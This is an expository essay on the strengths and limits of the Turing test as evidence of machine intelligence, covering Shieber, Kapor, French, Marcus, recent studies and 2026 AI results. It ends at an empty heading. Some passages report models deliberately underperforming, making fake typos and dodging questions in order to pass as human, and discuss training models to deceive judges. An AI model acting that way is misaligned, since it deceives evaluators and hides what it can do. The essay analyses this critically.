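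In the Turing test, the board is the set of all possible conversations, the red area contains those in which the machine responds sensibly, and each conversation with a judge is one dart. If the machine does well in at least three quarters of a large random sample, it would almost certainly do well in more than half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody will ever hold. The formula also applies to the questions in a single interview. If a judge draws 120 questions at random and the machine handles at least 90 of them sensibly, the chance that it could handle only half of all questions is below 1 in 1,800.

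A lookup table needs little space to store answers to the questions that judges actually ask, but the space needed to cover even half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. In a shorter version of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. It takes about 670 binary choices to distinguish 10²⁰⁰ cases, and English text carries about one bit per character. The table would therefore outgrow the universe after the judge had used about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would be enough.

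A machine that repeatedly passes an unrestricted test must therefore work out its replies without having stored them all. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and claims only that the chance of meeting one is too small to matter. He also says that he has refuted only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed.

His result offers little support for two-hour tests. If a minute or so of unrestricted questioning is enough to rule out pure storage, the case for the remaining time has to rest on testing how broad the machine's abilities are and how well it copes when a judge follows up on a weak answer.

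The proof also depends on how the judge picks the questions. Shieber compares a test with predictable questions to a "cooked demo", in which a presenter asks only what the program can handle. The transcript looks the same as one from an honest test, so it shouldn't convince anyone who didn't ask the questions. Anyone who reads about a pass has to trust that the judges chose their questions freely and kept them secret. One of Shieber's reviewers pointed out that most published science also requires trust, but laboratories can repeat an experiment, whereas questions are no longer unpredictable once they have been asked.

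Shieber describes another loophole, in which a six-line program can take two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as Jones does with the grandmasters. Each judge would then be talking to an intelligent human. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules for the bet have three judges interview the same machine and do not say whether the interviews may overlap, so the committee would be wise to hold them one at a time.

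### A machine trained for one game

Shieber's argument leaves open how a compact machine holds the conversation. It might draw on broad abilities, or its developers might have trained it to pass this test and do little else. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the second possibility with a story about a school inspector. The pupils talk impressively about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. Then the inspector learns that the headteacher knew which questions were coming and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. Their answers were real, but the inspector can no longer use them to judge the rest of the pupils' education.

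The post applies Campbell's law, which holds that an indicator becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions. On this view, passing the Turing test would have been excellent evidence of general ability in a machine that nobody had built to pass it. Developers who aim for a pass may produce what the post calls super-chatterbots, which are very good at conversation and not much else. With present methods, a developer could put a model through millions of practice interviews and reward it whenever the judge took it for a human. The model would improve at whatever the judges tended to ask about and would also learn to dodge questions it could not answer.

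Dennett anticipated this kind of cheating. In his essay, the town of Great Falls, Montana, could get onto the list of great cities by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef who can make quenelles, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The trick works because the town knows what the inspector will check, and supporters of the test say the inspector should have asked about something else. In an unrestricted test, developers have no fixed set of questions to prepare for. They could prepare a machine for the parade permit sentence, but not for every sentence of that kind, unless they taught it enough about the world to understand them. Supporters conclude that training for a game with unlimited questions amounts to training for general competence.

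This answer is persuasive as long as the questions are unpredictable. Human judges, however, have favourite puzzles, read the same articles about the failures of language models, and ask things that a person can answer in a minute or two. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test* argues that if a judge can think of a decisive question, so can the designer. The range of questions that judges actually ask is far too large to memorise but may still be much narrower than the range of work people do, so a machine could answer the questions very well and still be mediocre at the work. Shieber's formula does not account for this, because it assumes that questions are drawn at random from everything one could say in English. He does observe that judges who adapt their questions to earlier answers can make fewer errors than random questioning would, as an expert does when pursuing an evasion for twenty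 minutes.

Judges also have to be able to tell whether an answer is good. They can check a sum or a grid puzzle in seconds. If they ask for a plan to rescue a failing restaurant, they can judge whether it sounds sensible, but they won't find out whether it would work. Training a machine on judges' verdicts therefore rewards correct sums, but it rewards restaurant plans only for sounding sensible. Judges assess the human foils' plans the same way, and most of the foils could not rescue a restaurant either.

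Defenders of the test could respond by making it harder. *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post in favour of judging minds by their behaviour, raises the possibility of a machine that keeps passing for a week or a month. The practical tasks that Rahimov and colleagues suggest would let judges see whether a website works instead of reading a description of it. Both changes make a narrow machine less likely to pass, but they also make the test less like an interview and more like a trial period in a job.

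The concern about narrow machines was more pressing in the days of the Loebner Prize, when entrants wrote programs for the contest that could do nothing else. A developer entering a test today would probably start from a general-purpose language model and add a persona prompt. Such a model already writes software and answers exam questions, so if it passed, people could examine its other abilities directly. That makes the quick-probe assumption fairly easy to check. Someone could take a machine that had passed, give it a few hundred ordinary tasks that none of the judges had asked about, and count how many it could do.

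## The case that a machine without a body or a life will be found out

Mitch Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He accepted that the judge may ask about anything in human experience. He thought a machine could not prepare for such questions by reading, because people learn much of what they know by living and never write it down.

### Kapor's argument

Kapor (2002) begins *Why I Think I Will Win* with four features of human beings. They have bodies, which shape their existence in many ways. They constantly perceive and act on their surroundings, which matters as much to their experience as thinking does. Their emotions limit what they can think. They are conscious and can reflect on themselves. Kapor argues that a computer cannot have human experiences because it has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness.

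A machine without a body or a life might still learn about them second-hand. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge from scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor replies that people learn mainly from experience and add book learning to that. He argues that they cannot fully put into words most of what they know about sensation, perception and emotion, so a machine won't find it in books. He thinks a machine that had read a whole library would resemble a savant, with enormous knowledge and obvious gaps, and a smart judge would look for the gaps. Kapor gives no example of a question that would expose such a gap.

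His argument combines three claims:

- machines lack human experience;
- the lack shows in the text they write;
- a judge can find it in the time allowed.

Kapor's argument requires that machines lack experience, that this lack shows in their messages, and that a judge can find it in the time allowed. A machine with no experience would still pass if its messages didn't reveal this, or if the signs were so faint that a judge needed a week to find them. Most of his essay defends the first claim. He uses tacit knowledge to argue for the second, and he more or less assumes the third, that a smart judge will find the signs.

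### Dreyfus and Harnad

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued, notably in *What Computers Can't Do*, that human intelligence depends on bodily skill. An experienced driver changes gear by feel and could not list the rules, so a programmer has no rules to copy. But Dreyfus did not expect the Turing test to reveal this. The psychologist Robert French quotes him in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) as saying that nobody expects an intelligent robot to get across a busy street, and that to win Turing's game it has to compete only in "the more objective and disembodied areas of human behavior".

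The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 he compared a computer that handles only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad concluded that some words have to be grounded, or connected through the senses to the things they stand for.

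Harnad wanted a harder test than Turing's. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) describes his ranking of tests. T2 is Turing's typed test, and T3 is a robotic test in which the judge can also see, hear and touch the candidates. In T4, the machine and the human must match even in the colour of their blood and the wiring of their nerves. Harnad considers T3 the right level. *Turing Testing and the Game of Life* (Harnad, 2014) describes the aim as a system that can do everything a person with a mind can do, so well that people cannot tell it from a real person.

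Harnad's position supports Kapor's view of what machines lack, but not his prediction that judges will notice. According to the chatbot DeepSeek's summary of Harnad's views, included in the post *Afterthoughts on grounding* on Harnad's blog, language models can pass T2 without understanding anything. If so, Kapor could lose the bet even if he is right about human nature.

### French's subcognitive questions

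In a 1990 paper, French tried to show that a judge can use typed questions to reveal the associations that people form unconsciously over a lifetime. He called such questions subcognitive. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 of them to a sample of people from the same culture as the human candidate and records their average answers. She then asks both candidates the same questions, and the one whose answers are closer to the averages is almost certainly the human.

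In one question, the interrogator asks for a rating, from 0 to 10, of how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as Kellogg's name for a new breakfast cereal. The word is in no dictionary, but English speakers half-hear "ugly", "thug" and "ugh" in the first syllable and "blob" and "bog" in the second, which makes it a dreadful name for food. It is a much better name for big air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Suppose the sample's average ratings are 1 for the cereal and 8 for the bags. A foil who answers 2 and 7 is off by 2 points in total, while a machine with no feeling for the word that answers 5 both times is off by 7. Two questions prove little, because people's ratings differ too, but the gap should become clear over 50 or 100 questions.

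The judge would need a recent sample of human answers, because word associations change. French asks in one question about Flugblogs as the name of a computer company, and he wrote it before the word "blog" existed.

Ordinary words also work, according to French. The judge can ask the candidate to rate purses as weapons, or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them, but people who have done it make the connection at once. French argues that a rule against subcognitive questions would be hopeless, since any question that tests analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations.

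In 2000 French extended the method to questions about the body. The judge can ask each candidate to press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not move apart. A person finds this out in seconds, while a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of human muscles to work it out. French also asks what a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels most like, and reports that everyone he asked chose a foot waking up after being asleep. He concludes that Harnad's robotic test is unnecessary, because the typed test already detects physical differences.

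### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answers that machines will have bodies too, real or virtual. He agrees that emotion is central and calls responding well to it the most complex thing people do, but sees no reason why engineers could not understand and reproduce it. He also points out that the test measures performance, not conscious experience. In the statement he and Kapor published with the bet, he adds that the judge assesses whether a candidate reacts convincingly to emotions and sensations, so a machine could pass whether or not it felt anything.

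Kurzweil considers Kapor's point about book learning his most compelling. He replies that machines will also learn by dealing with people directly and by watching people deal with each other online. He admits that a machine has a harder task than the human foils because it has to defend an invented life, and concludes that it would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass.

A language model entered in a test today would have no body and would have learned mostly from recorded text, images and sound. Kurzweil's case against Kapor now depends mainly, therefore, on the distinction between performance and experience.

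People blind from birth give that distinction some support. They have never seen red, but they use the word correctly, know that blood and ripe strawberries are red, and can learn from other people's talk that orange is closer to red than to blue. A judge who discussed colours with them by text might not notice anything unusual. Language models can learn some of this in a similar way. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models recovered part of the structure of colour perception from text alone.

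The comparison with blindness is limited because a blind person still has touch, hearing, smell and a life among sighted people, and can use all of these to make sense of what others say about colour. A model trained only on text has nothing comparable. Blindness shows that one missing sense may not be visible in text, but not that the absence of every sense would go unnoticed. French would expect his questions to catch the blind person too, and he accepts that many intelligent people with disabilities or from other cultures would fail them.

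### Whether text contains what nobody writes down

Kapor argues that because people never state their tacit knowledge, a machine cannot learn it by reading. But a machine may be able to recover knowledge from patterns across millions of sentences, even if no single sentence states it.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried to answer French's questions with a simple program, PMI-IR, which used a search engine to count how often words appeared close together on about 350 million web pages. French had asked how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a glamorous actress, an accountant in a W. C. Fields film or a child's teddy bear. Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". He found them near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages that also mentioned a movie, and near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages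 that also contained "glamorous". He converted these rates to a scale from 1 to 10, which gave the teddy bear 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1. French's own intuitions put them in the same order.

The scores for "Flugly" as a name for an actress and for an accountant were based on only five pages in total. French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, add that Turney's search ignored the last three letters of "Flugly", and with them most of the word "ugly". It would therefore have given the same scores to "Fluviana", which would suit an actress. The program also did badly on new questions. It chose "John" from 20 names as the best for a father and also for a mother. When asked what lawyers are like, 26 students rated "slimeballs" near the top, but the program rated it below "kangaroos".

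French and Labiouse blamed the program's ignorance of context. Language models use context far better, and none of the leading ones would recommend John as a name for a mother. But a tactic French and Labiouse described could still work. The judge can try her questions on the program beforehand, discard those it answers as people do, and use the rest in the test.

French later became less confident that such a machine would be found out. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (2012), he imagines a machine with recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard, said and read, and suggests that it might build associations similar enough to a person's to pass. He also notes that someone has probably done the finger experiment and posted the result online. In the same year, he told the journalist Charles Q. Choi that he thought it possible for a computer to pass. His published examples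 are now of little use to a judge, since a language model may have been trained on his papers.

### How closely models match people's senses

Psychologists study sensory knowledge by asking people to rate how strongly they connect a word with a sense, such as "thunder" with hearing. Researchers now ask language models the same questions. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models can learn a good deal about emotion and mental imagery from language alone, but still know little about sensation and movement. These findings support Kapor's view about the body but not his view about feelings.

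The gap has since narrowed. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including taste and smell, touch, movement and emotion. They measured agreement with people's ratings by correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The best model reached about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* also finds that newer models follow people's sensory ratings more closely. Developers can improve a model's performance by training it on some of the human ratings, which led to a substantial improvement in a study cited in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*.

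Models can say how emotional a concept is when asked, but they do much worse when they have to produce associations themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and bodily experience. No model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.37, while the ceiling for people was about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

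This seems to be the kind of gap Kapor predicted, but a judge would find it harder to use than one would expect from the figures. The ceiling of 0.97 measures how closely one group of people matches another, but a judge questions individuals. One person's four associations for "justice" may look nothing like the average, so the judge would need answers for many words and a reliable way to sort them. A persona prompt might also tell the machine to mention feelings more often.

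Smell and touch may be more promising subjects for an interrogator. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) reports an attempt to predict the sensory associations of made-up words from representations that a computer had learned for real words. The predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste. The correlations for smell and touch were 0.18 and 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance. French's list of smells to rate, which includes a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor, may therefore be good test material.

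### A recent trial with made-up words

Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, ran an Italian test similar to French's rating game. They compared five language models with human volunteers in two experiments, each with 50 questions and 60 native speakers. In the first, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw a made-up word and chose between two real ones.

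When choosing between two made-up words, the models agreed with individual people between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only one result was clearly above chance, from Minerva, a small model trained largely on Italian. With two real words, four of the five models beat chance in at least one version of the experiment, and the best result was GPT-4o's 59.7%. Prompting the models to answer as young native speakers made no significant difference overall.

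The models' failure with made-up words probably has little to do with their lack of a body. An older program called fastText, which also has no body and represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, matched people's answers 66.3% of the time in the first experiment. The researchers had used fastText to select the words, which favours it, but the result still suggests that the associations are present in text and that the language models miss them. Chen and colleagues suggest that one cause may be how models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which preserves an Italian ending for small things, but it splits *silargloipe* into four meaningless pieces. Other models may learn the sounds and shapes of words better. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people could partly guess the meanings of words that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet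 had invented.

The Italian results also allow a rough estimate of whether French's method would work in two hours. On average, people disagreed about as much as they would if every question split them 71 to 29. With that split, a typical person would side with the majority on 71% of questions, and any two people would agree on 59%. A model that agreed with individuals 54% of the time, as several did in the first experiment, would side with the majority on about 60%. If the answers are independent, the human would score higher than the machine about 88% of the time over 50 questions and about 95% over 100, which would fit into a two-hour interview at one question a minute. Even with three foils, as in the bet, the machine would have the lowest score nearly nine times in ten.

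But much depends on which questions the judge asks. In the second experiment, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, so a judge could ask that kind of question for days without exposing the model. All five models are also older than those a developer would enter now.

### What typing hides

Machines are much easier to detect in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. They recorded 28 people talking to these systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and 397 others listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human. In 2,968 judgments, listeners took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. None of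 the systems passed, even though the researchers had removed recordings in which a system revealed what it was.

Li and colleagues then had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what had just been said. They did badly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or made breathing sounds. They were also too formal and agreeable, and tended to apologise and to praise whatever the other person said.

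Turing's rule that answers be typed removes breathing and intonation, and so hides some of the most direct signs that a machine has no body. Text still shows formality and flattery, but a persona prompt can tell a model to be blunt and casual. A judge could hear the candidates under the Metaculus rules for general AI, but not under the rules of the bet. The listeners in this experiment could not ask questions, so the experiment shows how easily people notice an artificial voice but is weak evidence of what an interrogator could find out.

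### What a judge could find in two hours

None of these studies can settle whether machines lack experience, because a model might match people's ratings without feeling anything, and a mismatch may come from the way software splits words. The studies do show that models' text differs from people's, most clearly in free associations and in choices between made-up words, though not all of the differences come from lacking a body. They give only indirect evidence on whether a judge could find these differences within hours, because the researchers collected answers to fixed questions and did not ask anyone to identify a machine.

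Judges are unlikely to identify the machine just by asking about human life. In shorter Turing tests, questions about human experience were among the least effective. A judge who asks what the sea smells like will probably get a good answer, since thousands of writers have described it. French's method is more demanding, because it compares many small judgments with those of a sample of people.

The judge also has to prepare. To discard the questions that a machine answers well, as French and Labiouse recommend, she needs access to that machine or a similar one, and its developers may keep it secret until the test. Even with access, she should try each question several times, because a model that fails a question once may get it right during the test. Chen and colleagues put the same questions to each model three times, and the models gave the same answer all three times on 16% to 60% of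 the questions, depending on the model and the prompt. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. Developers can prepare too, by polling people on thousands of similar questions and training the model on the answers.

A machine can also make excuses, for example that it lost its sense of smell years ago or grew up abroad. One such excuse is plausible, but a machine that needed a new one for every sense would soon look suspicious beside an expert foil who answered the questions.

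French never regarded such an exposure as a sign of low intelligence. In his 1990 paper he imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers decide that a machine certainly flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and jet aircraft all fail this test, because the philosophers can look for any difference, including the way a seagull dips in flight. Likewise, a judge who catches a machine through its opinion of Flugblogs learns that it is not human, but not what work it can do.

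## The case that the test measures the wrong thing

Kurzweil and Kapor disagree about whether a machine will pass, but both think the result would reveal something important about machines. Some critics doubt this because the test rewards deception and people are easy to deceive, so a pass would prove too little. Others say that judges may still recognise a machine long after it can do most valuable work, which would make a failure weak evidence too.

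Passing a test can be strong evidence that a machine is generally capable even if failing it is only weak evidence that the machine isn't. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being generally capable. In an easy test, capable machines pass 70% of the time and incapable ones 60%, so a pass raises that chance only to 54%. In a very hard test, capable machines pass 10% of the time, because experts notice some quirk in most of them, and incapable ones pass 1% of the time. A pass now raises the chance to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 48%.

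### What it takes to fool a judge

In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a machine had passed a standard three-party Turing test for the first time. In their study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to adopt a persona.

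The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that this hardly mattered, because the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility". He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing out that the paper is less convincing once you read the fine print. Marcus doesn't repeat Ord's objections, but he adds that the bar was too low and that the model needed coaching. He notes that without a persona prompt, ChatGPT did worse than ELIZA.

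That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.5, did about equally badly. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time. But the persona clearly mattered. The prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, it also told the model to make typing errors, be bad at maths and know little. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng similarly says that simulated typing errors may have helped programs in the Loebner Prize more than intelligence did.

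In Turing's own example, a player takes half a minute to answer a sum and gets it wrong, so pretending to be less able was part of the game from the start. Showing an ability that the human foil would lack counts against the machine. A pass therefore cannot show that a machine is better than the foil at anything, and a developer preparing for the test has to work on hiding skills that users would want.

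The interrogators mistook the machine for the human in 73% of games, which gives Marcus some support. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so they did notice a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The result depended on what they expected a human to sound like, and Jones and Bergen themselves regard the test as one of humanlikeness, not intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading model passed a Finnish test in which even judges with strong inside knowledge of the subject went wrong if they had outdated ideas of what AI can do.

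Marcus's other example is Eugene Goostman. When he asked whether it read *The New Yorker*, it said it had read so many books it couldn't remember which. He says that an untrained judge might fall for this, but that the evasions become obvious, "even irritating", to anyone who knows how such a program works. This is a good reason to use informed judges.

Marcus also points out that fooling many people briefly "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours", which no machine is known to have done. He says he wouldn't care much even if the bar were higher, and quotes the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal" for the field. But his main objection is that people are gullible, and trained judges with hours to question a machine should be much less so. His case is therefore weaker against a long expert test than against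 a five-minute one, though the long test would still reward a machine for hiding what it can do.

### Replies to the charge of deception

Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, blames the test's association with trickery on Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. In 1962 Weizenbaum published a paper on how to make a computer "appear" intelligent, and in 1966 he called his ELIZA experiment a striking form of Turing's test. Turing, by contrast, wanted a machine that had learned. In a 1951 lecture, he said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically developed a structure chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

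Gonçalves also shows that Turing knew how readily people see a mind in a machine. In 1948, Turing wrote that playing chess against a machine felt like a contest with something alive. Gonçalves suggests that Turing still preferred ordinary judges because experts err in the opposite direction. Once they can explain how a machine does something, they stop calling it intelligent, a habit now known as the AI effect.

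This clears Turing of encouraging superficial tricks, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to run a test. Judges cannot tell from a conversation how developers trained the machine, so the organisers would have to find out some other way. A persona prompt also looks much like the special "coaching" that Turing hoped to do without, although Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass. The AI effect is also not a strong reason to exclude experts. An interrogator only has to say which party is the machine, and an expert who believes no machine can think may still pick the wrong one.

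Others would keep the test but make it stricter. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the 2025 study (Matrice Jacobine, 2025), Toby Crisford described trying the researchers' online version of the test. He asked both parties how many words his opening sentence contained. The human correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled when he asked if they were sure. The machine answered eight, claimed to have recounted, and repeated its answer. Crisford thought that the five-minute test was probably a poor measure of AGI but that the Metaculus version was still really useful. The philosopher Markus Pantsar proposes introducing a machine into a community of people and passing it if they still cannot identify it after enough interactions.

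Crisford identified the machine by asking it to count the words in a short sentence, a skill that few jobs require. But he also worked on automating business tasks with language models, and found that they often struggled with things an average person could do in five minutes. In his experience, machines that were easy to recognise were also not very useful.

### Machines that remain recognisable

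In *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) expects AI systems' ability to pass as human to diverge from their economic effect. His title refers to the film *Blade Runner*, in which investigators can identify androids only by asking about very specific emotions and memories. He thinks it plausible that people will always have some such way to identify machines. Language models might write blandly, overuse certain phrases, miss jokes, or know little about things people seldom discuss, such as shame and intimate fears. These flaws need not limit their economic effect. For example, Sempere made a picture of himself with the image generator DALL-E 2, which was bad at details such as teeth, but he liked the picture enough to use it as his profile photograph.

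His list includes mannerisms, such as favourite phrases, but also weaknesses that would matter at work, such as difficulty producing original ideas. A machine's failure reveals almost nothing about its abilities if a judge identified it by its favourite phrases, but a good deal if it could not produce an original idea in two hours while the foils produced several. Judges would therefore have to record both their verdict and the answers that decided it.

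Defenders of the test can reply that imitating a person is itself an intellectual task. A machine that could do everything people do at a keyboard should be able to study how people write, notice its own habits and drop them. This is reasonable, but many capable people would fail the same standard. A brilliant physicist who learned English at thirty might never pass as a native Texan to a panel of Texans, even after years of practice, and that would be no reason to doubt their ability in physics.

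Sempere wrote his post after taking part in a forecast by the group Samotsvety. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, the group admitted that judges might still be able to unmask an AGI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high, and told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit". A commenter, aogara, found the test an odd thing to forecast and suggested other measures, including economic growth, the risk to human survival, and the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds that of every earlier year by 30%. Misha Yagudin replied for the group that reading the definition in spirit should avoid the edge cases. aogara accepted this but thought people treat AGI too much as a single thing. Sempere objected to economic growth as a measure because gross domestic product misses much of the value of something like Wikipedia.

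Yagudin's answer makes the forecasts more sensible but harder to check. If forecasters are not supposed to take the test literally, whether a machine literally passes or fails it cannot show whether they were right.

### What machines achieved in 2026

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the background. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such operator maps at least one line into itself, which lets mathematicians break the operator into simpler pieces. The problem is whether every bounded operator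 on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, also maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself.

A Claude model that Anthropic had not released proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, by constructing an operator with no invariant subspaces apart from the trivial ones. The proof comes with a version that a computer can check line by line. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the site rebuilt that version and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. Slang and typing errors may persuade a human judge, but not a proof checker. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), which appeared 11 days before Anthropic's release, reports that a mathematician at the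 company says he has solved another famous problem with Claude's help.

The other example comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to a new programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Jarred Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. With Claude it took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model wrote code at the same time, and two other copies checked every line for mistakes. Sumner supervised throughout, and a test suite with a million checks showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's estimate that the work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and his remark that "barely anyone noticed" when the new version went into use in June. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in reporting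 success, but the program is in daily use and others can test it.

These results don't yet confirm Sempere's prediction, because nobody is known to have run a long expert test, and so no machine is known to have failed one. To show that the test is a bad proxy in the way Sempere expects, expert judges would have to question one of these models for two hours and identify it as a machine through something irrelevant to its work. The model might pass instead, and then the test would agree with the other evidence.

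The model might also fail because of real weaknesses that mathematics and programming don't expose. Both tasks had an exact goal and an automatic way to check the result, which most paid work lacks. A manager deciding whether to close a branch office, for example, can't run a million checks on the decision. These achievements therefore show extraordinary ability in some kinds of work, but not that machines can do most valuable work. A test of breadth could reasonably give a less impressive result.

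Nobody has run the test, and a lack of interest seems a more likely reason than cost. Marcus says that few people in AI take the test seriously, and developers mostly want their models to do useful work. Cost is an unlikely obstacle because a session of three trials under the rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet takes 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils'. At $300 an hour, that comes to $37,800, less than a quarter of the estimated price of the Bun rewrite. Marcus says nobody has fully built his own alternative either, in which a machine would answer detailed questions about television programmes it had just watched, but he estimates that building it would cost $25 million or more.

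### Whether critics keep moving the goalposts

Some writers think people would dismiss any pass. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news because people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. A comment in *Nature*, excerpted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, lists the 73% result alongside gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and other achievements, and concludes that machines seem to have reached human-level intelligence.

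The charge is fair against anyone who praised the five-minute test until a machine passed it. It doesn't apply to the long test, because Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two hours in 2002, when no program came close to passing. The Turing test also adds little to the argument in the *Nature* comment, which could still rely on the olympiad medal and the proofs without it. The test alone would provide evidence from only a few minutes of chat.

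### Giving up the human yardstick

In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors published an article in *Science* that rejects imitation of humans as a way to measure progress in AI. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, says that researchers largely stopped using the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The *Science* authors argue that its focus on human-like intelligence nevertheless still shapes how people talk about AGI and superintelligence. They propose to evaluate AI from three standpoints:

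- diversity, or whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role;
- partnership, or whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent and less skilled;
- systemicity, or whether its use benefits society as a whole over the longer term.

Sempere thinks the test may fail to detect a machine with great general ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues go further and doubt that machines are progressing towards a human level along a single scale. A model that can settle a famous problem in mathematics but might still be identified as a machine by its phrasing fits their description well.

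Hernández-Orallo argued earlier, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, that machines should replace humans as judges too. Mengmi Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tried this in part in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, using 10 AI judges alongside 1,916 human ones. Machine judges might be harder to charm, but they might also notice statistical traces that no person would see. If so, more capable machines would still fail for reasons unrelated to their abilities.

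The *Science* proposal suits a hospital choosing a diagnostic system or a government deciding what to regulate. It is less useful to forecasters, because none of the three standpoints describes an event that can be said to have happened or not by a certain date. Two of them also concern whether AI benefits people, and a very capable system might do harm. Forecasting when machines will be able to do most human jobs still requires comparing them with humans, but the machines don't have to pretend to be human. Sumner, for example, compared Claude's 11 days with a team's year without testing whether Claude could pass for a human engineer.

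## Do longer conversations expose machines?

The two-hour requirement is based on the assumption that every extra question gives the judge a little more evidence. If so, a machine that passes a five-minute test may still have almost no chance of passing a long one. Researchers have tested language models in games of five minutes, fifteen minutes and unlimited length. In one experiment almost every interrogator identified the machine, but in another most interrogators picked it as the human.

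### How faint clues add up

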